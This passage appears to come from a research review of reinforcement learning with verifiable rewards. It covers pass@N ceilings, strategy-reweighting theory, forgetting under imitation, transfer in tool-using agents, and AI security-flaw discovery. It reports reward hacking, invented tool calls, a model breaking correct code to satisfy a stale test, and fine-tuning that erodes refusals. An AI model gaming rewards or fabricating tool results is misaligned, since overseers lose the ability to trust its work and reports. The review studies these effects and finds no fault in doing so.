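Yue and colleagues looked for that evidence by comparing pass@1 with pass@N, for N up to 1,024. In one experiment, they used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
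|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The base model could solve 69.1% of the Omni-MATH test problems in 256 tries, but only 10.2% in one. Training nearly tripled the one-try score, with most of the gain in the first 150 steps. It also lowered the 256-try score by about five points, or some 43 problems, and most of that loss came later.

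Other models showed the same crossover in mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained model led at first, and the base model caught up after tens to hundreds of attempts. On one science and mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

The loss did not occur with every training algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six, of which three left pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems very slightly above the base model's and three left it below. All six raised pass@1 by at least 13 points. A safer reading is that RLVR made the model much more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve, and that longer training on the same problems began to narrow that range.

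A comparison of individual problems gives a similar result, with the trained model solving almost none that the base model had not. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

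Lucky guesses and memorised answers could both inflate the mathematics results. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the hardest AIME questions that each model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for five of the six questions they could judge from the base model, and for four of six from the trained model. Wu and colleagues showed that a related Qwen model had memorised much of MATH-500, and a base model with stored answers would appear able to solve more problems than it can. The coding results are less open to both objections, because a program has to pass tests and the problems date from August 2024 to January 2025.

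Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model. They found that the base model could predict the trained model's answers about as well as its own most likely answers. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two problems and the measure averages over every token. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the base model would take one time in a thousand, that step changes the average by less than 1%, yet the base model would almost never find the solution.

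### Why RLVR gets stuck, and how little it takes to free it

One simple explanation for the ceiling is that, under this training algorithm, the model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, and those are the problems it would need to learn from to extend what it can solve.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with a little outside help. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of its ability, then picked ten problems that it could solve only after many attempts and ten that it could not solve at all. A stronger model wrote solutions to these 20 problems. The researchers briefly trained the weaker model to imitate the solutions, then trained it with ordinary RLVR. They repeated the cycle three times.

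Across five models and three mathematics tests, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points from the base model, while the version with teacher solutions raised it by 9.8 points. This supports Yue and colleagues on ordinary RLVR, but it also makes the ceiling look much less fixed, because a few dozen teacher solutions were enough to raise it.

Imitation on a larger scale can do the same. Yue and colleagues found that a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate R1's solutions scored clearly higher than the original at every number of attempts. Commercial models usually go through both imitation and reinforcement learning, so a ceiling measured for reinforcement learning alone may not apply to them.

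### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Reweighting can explain why a model gets better at the problems it practises, but not yet why practice on mathematics would change how it handles a planning task. Cheng and colleagues propose a mechanism for this transfer and prove its consequences. They treat every answer as two decisions, in which the model first picks a strategy from a fixed list, such as "sort the numbers, then search" or "compare every pair", and then carries it out.

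1. Before training, the model has some probability of picking each strategy on each problem. These probabilities depend on its *features* for the problem, the internal numbers with which it represents the problem.
2. On each training problem, reinforcement learning raises the probability of the strategies that lead to correct answers and lowers the rest.
3. The same weights serve all problems, so the new preference spreads. How far it spreads to a new problem depends on the *overlap* between the features of the two problems, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.
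4. For a new problem, each strategy gets a total, which is the sum of the overlaps with all the training problems where that strategy works. After long enough training, only the strategies with the highest total survive. They keep the proportions they had in the base model.

The transfer theorem follows from the last step. Let F be the set of strategies that training favours on the new problem, and W the set of strategies that actually work on it. Then:

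P(the trained model picks a working strategy) = P_base(F and W) ÷ P_base(F)

The trained model behaves as the base model would if it could use only the strategies that training favoured. Its score on a new problem rises if most of those strategies work there and falls to zero if none do, however good the base model was.

An invented example shows both outcomes. Suppose a base model uses strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and always carries out its chosen strategy correctly. The training problems reward A and B equally and never reward C. After training, the probabilities are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A, 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for B and 0 for C.

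| New task | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B works | 0.30 | 0.375 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Only C works | 0.20 | 0 | 97.2% | 0% |

The model has learned no new method, but one skill has improved and another has disappeared. A developer who tested only tasks that need B would call this successful transfer.

Real training stops well before this limit, but the theorem also covers any earlier point in training. The probability of a strategy on the new problem is then proportional to its base probability multiplied, for each training problem, by the factor by which its probability has changed there, raised to the power of the overlap. Suppose that training has so far cut C from 0.20 to 0.04 on the training problems and raised A to 0.60 and B to 0.36, and that the new problem has an overlap of 0.5 with them. Then C falls only to about 0.09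 on the new problem, and its pass@16 to about 79%. A model can therefore forget a lot before a test with many attempts shows much of the loss.

In this model, supervised fine-tuning keeps only the strategies with the most support among the written solutions. If the solutions in the example always used A, then B would disappear as well, even though it works on the training problems. Reinforcement learning keeps all strategies that earn the reward equally often, so it preserves more of the base model's variety.

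The assumptions are strong:

- The features stay fixed, so training changes the model's preferences and never how it represents a problem.
- Training problems don't overlap with one another, or at least none of them is a combination of the others, and the model has enough parameters to fit them all.
- Training includes a penalty for drifting from the base model. The formula holds as that penalty shrinks towards zero and training runs to its end.
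- To turn strategy choices into scores, the theorem also assumes that practice does not change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new problem.

Real models probably break all of these assumptions to some degree. Because the list of strategies is fixed, the theory also can't represent any new skill that appears. It shows that reweighting is enough to produce transfer, forgetting and changes in pass@N, but not whether other mechanisms also contribute.

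One result also fits the theory poorly. In the theory, the drift penalty preserves variety, because without it the model collapses onto the working strategies it was most likely to use at the start. When Yue and colleagues added such a penalty to their training, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@128 was much lower.

### What changes in the written solutions

Cheng and colleagues based the theory on real answers to 240 questions from six tests of mathematics, science and code. They collected 16 answers to each question from Qwen3-14B-Base and 16 from the copy trained on mathematics. A language model sorted the answers, with their sources hidden, by *route*, meaning the main idea behind the solution regardless of notation or mistakes. A second language model checked the sorting.

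The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). The biggest drops were in coding. On one question about finding the closest pair of numbers in a list, the base model used three routes across 16 answers, and eight of those answers used binary search, a fast way to look something up in a sorted list. All 16 of the trained model's answers did.

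Some evidence seems to favour the new-skills account, because 12.7% of the trained model's answers (487 of 3,840) followed a route that none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question used. On one question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared positions in a text one pair at a time, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search.

But 16 answers is a small sample. A route that the base model takes 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time, and zero out of 16 is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. A second batch of 16 base answers would also contain some routes missing from the first, and the 12.7% needs to be compared with that figure. The model already knew binary search, since it used the method on the other question. Training may have made it more likely to use the method here, as the strategy theory predicts.

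The clearest case of a lost strategy comes from the copy trained on mathematics and code together. One programming question asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. A program that compares every pair is too slow, but one that sorts the numbers first is fast enough. The base model solved this in 375 of 1,024 attempts. The trained copy failed all 1,024 because every program it wrote ran out of time. A drop this large is very unlikely to be chance, and it happened even though the copy had practised programming.

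Strategy preferences may also explain some of the stranger losses outside mathematics. One item in a test of calling software tools requires the model to request five facts about axolotls with a single call. The base model did so. The copy trained on mathematics made the same call, then invented a continuation of the conversation and called the tool again, which counted as an error. Continuing to work usually helps in mathematics, but Cheng and colleagues don't show that this caused the habit.

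### When training widens the range

Cheng and colleagues contrast Yue's finding that the range narrows with *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which reports that prolonged reinforcement learning broadens the set of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues find both narrowing and broadening in their own measurements. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-14B-Base and for copies trained on mathematics alone or on both mathematics and code.

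| Test | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, maths | Pass@1024, base | Pass@1024, maths | Pass@1024, maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 95.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 |
| GPQA | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

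The large change is on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that neither model had practised and that the base model rarely solves. The model's pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51% after practice on mathematics, and to 67% after practice on mathematics and code. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose, from 16% to 30%, although its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

Several of the other changes mean little. GPQA is multiple choice, so a model that varies its answers will eventually pick every correct letter over 1,024 attempts, and the trained model's lower score may only mean that it repeats its wrong answers more consistently. The change on each AIME set comes from two questions. On AIME 2024, the trained model never solved two questions that the base model had solved, one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved two questions that the base model never had, one of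 them once and the other 24 times.

In the strategy theory, pass@N at large N depends almost entirely on problems where the chance of success is around 1 in N. Training can raise or lower the chance on such a problem without adding or removing any strategy. For N = 1,024, suppose the base model's chance is below 0.024% on a fifth of the problems, and after training it is above 0.29% on all but a twentieth. Then, by the theorem, pass@1024 rises by more than five points. This would reconcile *ProRL* with Yue and colleagues. If the base model can solve only a narrow range of problems, training has room to widen it, but on a test where the base model already solves 96% with enough tries, training can do little except lose a few. Cheng and colleagues find that large gains tend to come where the base model starts low.

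The explanation is plausible, but the dispute is hard to settle because a language model gives some tiny probability to nearly any text, so someone can always describe a "new" skill as a very rare old one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to practical numbers of attempts. On one programming question, the base model failed all 1,024 attempts, while the copy trained on mathematics and code succeeded in 74. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts rules out a success rate above roughly 0.3%, so either the skill was new or training made it at least 24 times as common, a distinction that hardly matters to someone using the model.

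### Why imitation does more damage

The low-disturbance account starts from measurements of how far training moves a model. Huan and colleagues had each trained copy of Qwen3-14B-Base write answers, then checked where the base model would have ranked each token among its possible choices. Tokens in the RLVR copy's answers were on average 0.98 places away from their rank in the base model, compared with 10.6 places for the SFT copy trained on short solutions. On MATH-500, the RLVR copy's divergence from the base model was 0.084 and the SFT copy's was 0.372.

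On a short puzzle about the weights of imaginary objects, 15 tokens changed rank in the RLVR copy's answer and 390 in an SFT copy's. The 15 included "Now", "define" and "add", words that tend to appear where a solution takes its next step. This also fits reweighting, because the base model was already likely to write nearly everything the RLVR copy wrote, apart from a few words that can set the direction of a solution.

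Measurements of the models' internal activity are harder to use. Huan and colleagues reduced the activity in each layer to its two main directions of variation and measured how far the average position moved during training. On tests of science, code, planning and healthcare, it moved 3.5 units in the RLVR copy, compared with 6.7 and 10.9 in the SFT copies. But on tests that need little reasoning, this distance was a poor guide to which copy forgot more, both between the two SFT copies and between RLVR and SFT. The SFT copy trained on short solutions moved 113.7 units, about three times as far as the other, and still scored higher.

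A possible cause is the way SFT penalises a model when it imitates text. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token the model thought 50% likely adds 0.69 and one it thought 1% likely adds 4.6. Text unlike the model's own contains many tokens with high penalties, and *TMS* (2026) argues that the large corrections they produce affect unrelated skills. In its example, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to imitate mathematics solutions. After about 1,000 steps, the model's fit to new mathematics solutions began to get worse. Its mathematics score still rose slowly, but its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, collapsed.

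If that explanation is right, SFT on text close to the model's own should do less harm. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to reason more briefly. In both, the model wrote eight answers per question and learned to imitate those that were correct and short enough. In one version it wrote new answers at every step, and in the other it trained on answers it had written in advance, enough for 50 steps at a time. Training on new answers made its reasoning much shorter without loss of accuracy. Training on the older answers shortened it only a little and substantially reduced accuracy on MATH-500.

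So within a few dozen steps, even a model's own earlier answers can become unlike what it would now write. This supports the finding by Huan and colleagues that the source of the text matters more than whether training uses rewards, at least for the skill being trained, since the comparison used a mathematics test. For other skills, *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) found that rewriting the training data to resemble the model's own output reduced forgetting on general reasoning tests, but no version of SFT eliminated forgetting when the original data was too far from what the model would write.

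Imitation does not always do harm. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), light imitation training taught the target skill efficiently, and the harm came with narrow data and heavy training. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In a simplified model, SFT carries over to new kinds of problem as long as each method those problems need appears often enough in the training solutions. Cheng and colleagues' theory is consistent with this, because it is the strategies missing from the solutions that imitation suppresses.

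### What each account predicts for hazardous skills

If the strong form of the new-skills account were right, practice on mathematics and code could create a hazardous skill that no amount of testing could have found in the base model. Evidence from training on single-answer problems mostly contradicts this, but it applies much less to training in which a model acts, sees the result and tries again. Yue and colleagues suggest that such interaction might let a model gather experience that its pretraining never contained.

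The low-disturbance account implies that RLVR will leave what a model learned in pretraining largely intact, including hazardous knowledge, and that imitation will erode refusals of harmful requests more than RLVR does. On one refusal test, the score of the Qwen copy that imitated mathematics solutions fell from 74.0% to 24.5%, though some of that drop may come from answers that ran past the length limit.

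Under the reweighting account, reinforcement learning can only bring out what a model learned in pretraining or later imitation. If the model never learned how a certain kind of attack works, training on algebra won't teach it. This is the reasoning behind proposals to remove hazardous knowledge from pretraining data. Developers can also have the base model attempt a hazardous task hundreds of times before reinforcement learning begins, and treat any success as a sign that training might make the skill routine.

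However, the ceiling may be well above current performance. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained models' pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so better training methods could improve performance a lot without teaching the model anything new.

How much a higher pass@1 matters depends partly on whether a user can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who can run an exploit and see whether it works could already sample a base model hundreds of times and keep the one that succeeds, so reinforcement learning mainly saves them money. Someone following a laboratory procedure can't cheaply test hundreds of versions, so a higher pass@1 could make an otherwise useless model useful to them.

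Reliability also compounds across steps. If a job needs ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it finishes the job about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it finishes about one time in three. A model that already knew how to do every step could therefore gain a hazardous ability by becoming more reliable.

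## Does the gain carry over to agents that use tools over many steps?

Unlike a model answering a mathematics question, an agent has to act to get the information it needs. It may take a hundred actions before anyone checks the outcome.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) describes multi-step tool use as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formal model of acting on limited information. The environment has a state, such as the contents of every file in a software project, and the agent sees only the part that its last action revealed. Its actions also change the state, sometimes for the worse, so it has to notice and repair its own mistakes.

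Long tasks are also hard to keep track of. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, analyzed one successful attempt at an office task and found 53 goals and subgoals, nested up to ten levels deep, which the model worked through in 42 tool calls. A fact the agent finds while working on one subgoal, such as a contract's renewal date, can determine what it should do for another.

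Training is also harder because the score comes so late. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group at Surge AI, describes an attempt to reward the model for completing parts of a job. The model learned to collect these rewards instead of finishing the job, so the researchers went back to one score per attempt. The agent also needs enough room to explore. When Wang and Ammanabrolu allowed Qwen3-8B only 10 tool calls for each software repair, its success rate was 3% both before and after reinforcement learning. With 40 calls and twice the text allowance, training raised it from 4% to 22%.

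### Mathematics practice with a Python interpreter

Like the earlier studies, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models only on mathematics problems, but they let the models, from the Qwen2.5 family, write Python code, run it and read the output. The models could do this for up to five rounds per problem at first and up to ten later. The training rewarded correct answers and correctly formatted tool calls.

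They then tested the models on GPQA, on TheoremQA (questions that require applying a theorem) and on WebInstruct, a mixed set that includes physics, biology, business and philosophy. The table gives percentage scores.

| Model | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no tool | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 | 51.9 | 1.1 |
| 7B, tool but no training | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 18.0 | 0.6 |
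| 7B, tool and training | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 | 86.0 | 36.7 |
| 32B, no tool | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 | 43.1 | 1.6 |
| 32B, tool but no training | 35.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 | 37.0 | 5.0 |
| 32B, tool and training | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 | 93.8 | 56.7 |

Before training on mathematics, the models mostly did worse with the Python interpreter than without it, but afterwards they did better with it on every test. On a chemistry question, for instance, a trained model used Python to check that its proposed gas pressures satisfied the equilibrium equation.

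Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned to use a tool, a skill separate from subject knowledge. Their best evidence comes from removing parts of the method. Without the two-part reward, the 7B model still reached 23.5% on AIME 2025, far above its starting point, but it scored 60.2% on WebInstruct, no better than the untrained model without a tool. The 32B model showed the same pattern, scoring 68.9% on WebInstruct against 68.5% for the untrained model. So a large gain in mathematics brought almost no gain on WebInstruct unless training also rewarded well-formed tool calls.

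The size of the gain is less certain. Some figures in the paper's prose don't match its tables. The paper also describes the untrained comparison model as instruction-tuned but the training as starting from a raw pretrained model, so the two may not share a starting point. The tasks are also single, fully stated questions, and ten rounds with a calculator-like tool are very different from a day's work in a software project.

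### From office work to software repair

In Surge AI's office-work experiment, Mehta and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 agent tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsing and command-line work. None involved software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 tool calls and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens, and a program scored the result against a list of criteria.

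The base model rarely completed these tasks, so the researchers first trained it with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 good attempts by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, then with reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

| Test | What it covers | Base | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | Same kind as the training tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long jobs with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
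| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs to real software projects | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line jobs | 44.9 | 47.7 |

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, so the gain is about 42 tasks. Ritchie and colleagues found 77 tasks that the trained model solved and the base model failed, which implies about 35 that only the base model solved. A split of 77 to 35 would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good, so the gain is probably not just luck on the test. The Terminal-Bench gain is only two or three tasks, and the training data included terminal work.

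On software tasks, the trained model also used a standard testing program in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5% before training. Its final changes added 112 lines on average, compared with 416 for the base model, and it spent less effort rereading earlier material.

The researchers found similar mistakes in both kinds of work. In a course-scheduling task, the base model noted that every course had to be at second-year level and rejected a statistics course for that reason. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it put the same course back. In a software task, the base model wrote a correct parser and then broke it to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model kept to the original requirement both times.

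It is unclear how much of this came from reinforcement learning, because the researchers did not test the two training stages separately, and the model may have picked up the habit of checking its work by imitating Kimi K2.6. The reward also gave attempts that met fewer than half the criteria up to 0.40 out of 1 for making six tool calls, using more than three different tools and ending normally, so some of the gain may come from trying harder and finishing. The researchers picked their examples from the 77 newly solved tasks, so the examples don't help explain the 35 or so tasks that the model no longer solved.

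### Seventeen hundred coding tasks

Surge's later study removes the imitation stage and moves the training much closer to the tests. Mehta and colleagues point out that most open projects in this area test coding agents on benchmarks in the same format as the training data. One example is SWE-RL, which rewards a model for writing software changes similar to real ones. Mehta and colleagues wanted to know whether gains persist when the benchmark, harness and length of job change.

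The researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. In 1,000 of the 1,700 training tasks, the model had to make a specified change to a real software project. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour, and other tests checked that existing features still worked. The other 700 tasks were command-line jobs with hidden checks of the final result.

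The partial-credit reward dropped to zero if the model broke any existing feature, so an attempt that met all 12 new requirements but failed one of 100 older tests earned nothing. Training made one pass through the tasks, about 13,800 attempts in total. R1-Zero's training used millions of attempts, though each was much shorter.

| Test | Tasks | Harness | Base | Trained | 95% interval for the gain |
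|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Similar to training | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE (new features) | 113 | Similar to training | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Terminus 2, unfamiliar | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Similar to training | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | Similar to training | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
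| SWE-Marathon (whole systems) | 20 | Claude Code, unfamiliar | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, so none of those three gains is convincing alone, but the combined evidence is. When the researchers pooled the tests, they estimated an average gain of 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. They counted Terminal-Bench 4 but not Terminal-Bench 3, because one is a revision of the other. The gain also held up when they pooled only tests released after they had collected the training data.

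Those intervals account for luck in which tasks a model solves, but not for luck in the single training run. Surge, which sells this kind of training data, also ran each test only once. However, the researchers chose the final checkpoint in advance, did not tune any settings on the tests, and say they evaluated only these six benchmarks.

The evidence that skills carried over to unfamiliar harnesses is weaker than the two large gains suggest. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 baseline comes from a public leaderboard. On DeepSWE, a leaderboard baseline differed by several points from Surge's own run, so the Terminal-Bench gain could be overstated or understated. On SWE-Marathon, the test least like the training tasks, the trained model solved five tasks and the baseline solved one. That is encouraging, but the gain would have halved if two tasks had gone the other way.

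Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes security and scientific computing, and Terminal-Bench 3 covers seven fields, among them science, security and hardware. The study doesn't report separate scores for any of these fields. A breakdown by field on Terminal-Bench 3 would mean little, because the trained model solved only eight tasks in total.

### A way of finishing work

Mehta and colleagues argue that the model learned "a way of finishing work" and gained little new knowledge. They first note that most of the base model's failures on DeepSWE were close to succeeding. Half of the 83 failed runs passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% broke nothing that had worked before.

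One task listed 20 requirements for FastAPI, a framework for building web services. The base model built nearly everything but attached two functions to the wrong part of the program, and it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137. The researchers found three other recurring faults in the base model's work, each with a counterpart in the trained model's habits:

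- It tested only the cases its own program already handled. The trained model took its test cases from the specification.
- It broke old features while adding new ones. The trained model first listed what had to stay the same.
- It checked its answer against its own assumptions. The trained model built an independent check.

The last habit appeared in a scientific computing task. The base model treated a two-dimensional problem as effectively one-dimensional, then tested its program against data built on the same assumption. The trained model first chose a two-dimensional solution, then worked out which input would produce it. This gave it a reliable test, which exposed an error. The training set had no tasks of this type, so the model must have learned the technique earlier, which fits the reweighting account.

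Reliability compounds across requirements as well as steps. Suppose every DeepSWE task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each with the same probability. A model that met each requirement 94.3% of the time would pass 31.0% of tasks, and one that met each 95.9% of the time would pass 43.4%. Under these simplified assumptions, an improvement of less than two percentage points per requirement is enough to raise the pass rate by about 12 points.

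The median number of steps fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, so taking more steps does not explain the result.

The explanation is still partly post hoc. The detailed examples all come from tasks that the trained model newly solved, and the researchers matched each improvement to a feature of their reward without removing that feature to test whether the improvement disappeared. The study also reports only pass@1, and without pass@N scores we can't tell how much of the gain is new ability.

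### How far does it stretch to longer jobs?

Wang and Ammanabrolu tested the effect of task length in a more controlled way, though in a toy setting. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on text adventure games with two rooms, three objects and a shortest solution of four steps. On games with the same solution length but eight rooms and twelve objects, its success rate rose from 3% to 27%, compared with 51% after training directly on those games. On games with four rooms, six objects and an eight-step solution, it rose from 1% to 12%, about a fifth of the gain from direct training, which raised it to 59%.

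Two larger projects report gains on long tasks outside games. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained in many synthetic environments improved on Qwen3-8B across 17 benchmarks, with the largest gains on long search and coding tasks. *KLong* (2026) reports smaller gains from training for very long tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, rose from 60.8% to 62.8%, and its score on the hard part of Terminal-Bench rose from 14.58% to 16.67%. The Terminal-Bench scores match 7 and 8 successes out of 48, so that gain may be a single task. Its score on a security benchmark rose from 5.00% to 7.67%.

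### When better reasoning makes a worse agent

Reasoning practice can also make a model worse at using tools. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, mathematics training had this effect on Qwen but not on Gemma. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied one kind of damage by testing what a model does when it lacks the tool it needs.

Researchers wrote requests that called for 296 different tools. In one setting the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to admit that it could not help. A second language model judged whether the first had invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use tasks, both with and without a written reasoning step before each call.

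| Model | Invented calls, no tools (%) | Wrong calls, irrelevant tool (%) | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

The version with reasoning also improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on a separate tool-calling benchmark, so a developer who looked only at such scores would have concluded that the agent had improved. Practice on school mathematics problems alone, without tools, also made both kinds of error more common as training went on.

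Yin, Sha and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step, rather than reinforcement learning in general, is most closely linked to the increase. Their comparison does not fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because the version with reasoning also learned the training tasks much better. A model that becomes good at tasks that reward tool calls may call tools more, whatever made it good at them.

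The effect may also be smaller in newer models. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B invented tools for 5.4% of requests when it had none, compared with 4.1% with the mode off, a difference of about four requests. The gap was larger when the model had an irrelevant tool, at 56.8% against 36.2%. Each test also covered only a single step. In a working harness, a call to a tool that does not exist usually returns an error, and the agent can try something else. If the agent also invents the tool's output, it doesn't get that error.

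An explicit instruction not to use missing tools reduced the rate of this habit only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest and invented answers reduced it to 55.8%, but the score on the tool-use tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

The same tension appears in released models. *CRANE* (Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Qwen models, one tuned to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. On Roo-Eval, a set of coding tasks for agents, the reasoning version of the 30-billion-parameter model scored 34.9% and the instruction version 46.7%. For the 80-billion-parameter model, the scores were 35.4% and 72.8%. The reasoning versions wrote about 2.7 times as much text. In one example, the reasoning model reasoned at great length, then sent a malformed edit and ran no tests.

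These are finished commercial models that may differ in more than their reasoning training, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the deficit. In *CRANE*, Zhu and colleagues also took the difference in weights between the reasoning and instruction versions and added selected parts of it to the instruction version, while protecting the parts that control the format of tool calls. Without further training, the combined 30-billion-parameter model scored 66.2%, well above both originals. This suggests that better reasoning can help an agent if it does not disrupt how the agent uses its tools.

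### If skills transfer, why buy so many environments?

AI developers buy training environments, the simulated workplaces in which agents practise, from companies such as Surge AI. A sceptic can take this demand as evidence against transfer between skills. If practice on spreadsheets taught a model to repair software, a developer could stop after buying a few good environments. Developers instead keep paying for new ones in every field, which suggests that agents learn mostly what they practise.

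The argument against automatic transfer is a good one, and the experiments support it. Training on office tasks raised the score on held-out office tasks by 17.5 points and the score on software repairs by 5.8 points. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the ratio of these gains is only a rough measure of transfer, but a developer selling a coding assistant would still want to train on coding tasks.

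Developers could also want new environments even if much of the skill transfers between tasks. In the office-work experiment, a second and third pass over the same 363 tasks made the model worse, which Mehta and colleagues take as a sign that it was overfitting and needed more varied tasks. If so, developers have to buy new environments even to improve a general habit such as checking one's work. Competition adds to the demand, since a few extra points on a customer's kind of job may be worth more than the tasks cost. Surge sells such tasks, so it gains if buyers believe that they improve skills well beyond the tasks themselves.

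Developers also buy practice only in skills they want to improve faster than transfer would improve them. They have no reason to buy it for skills they would rather the model lacked, so demand doesn't show how much of those skills the model picks up from its other training.

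## Does better coding make a model better at finding and exploiting security flaws?

It probably does, but no published experiment shows by how much. The studies of coding agents mostly left security out of their tests or mixed it into an overall score. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's statement about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Outsiders have since tested the model's security skills, but they can't test what produced those skills because Anthropic has published very little about its training.

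### Which parts are ordinary programming

Much of vulnerability discovery looks like debugging. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, start the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming harness, and give it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, adds debugging output if needed, and writes a report with an input that demonstrates the problem. Little in this set-up is specific to security apart from the request.

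One of the flaws it found was in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. The code used a certain number to mean "nothing here yet" and assumed that number would never turn up as a real value, but in a very unusual video it could. The mistake dated from 2003 and became a security flaw when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Human reviewers and automated tests that feed the program millions of random files all missed it. Programmers have to question the same sort of assumption when they look for everyday bugs.

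Discovery is also easy to check, at least for memory errors, which standard tools detect automatically. All 112 flaws that Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 reported to the makers of the Firefox browser were real.

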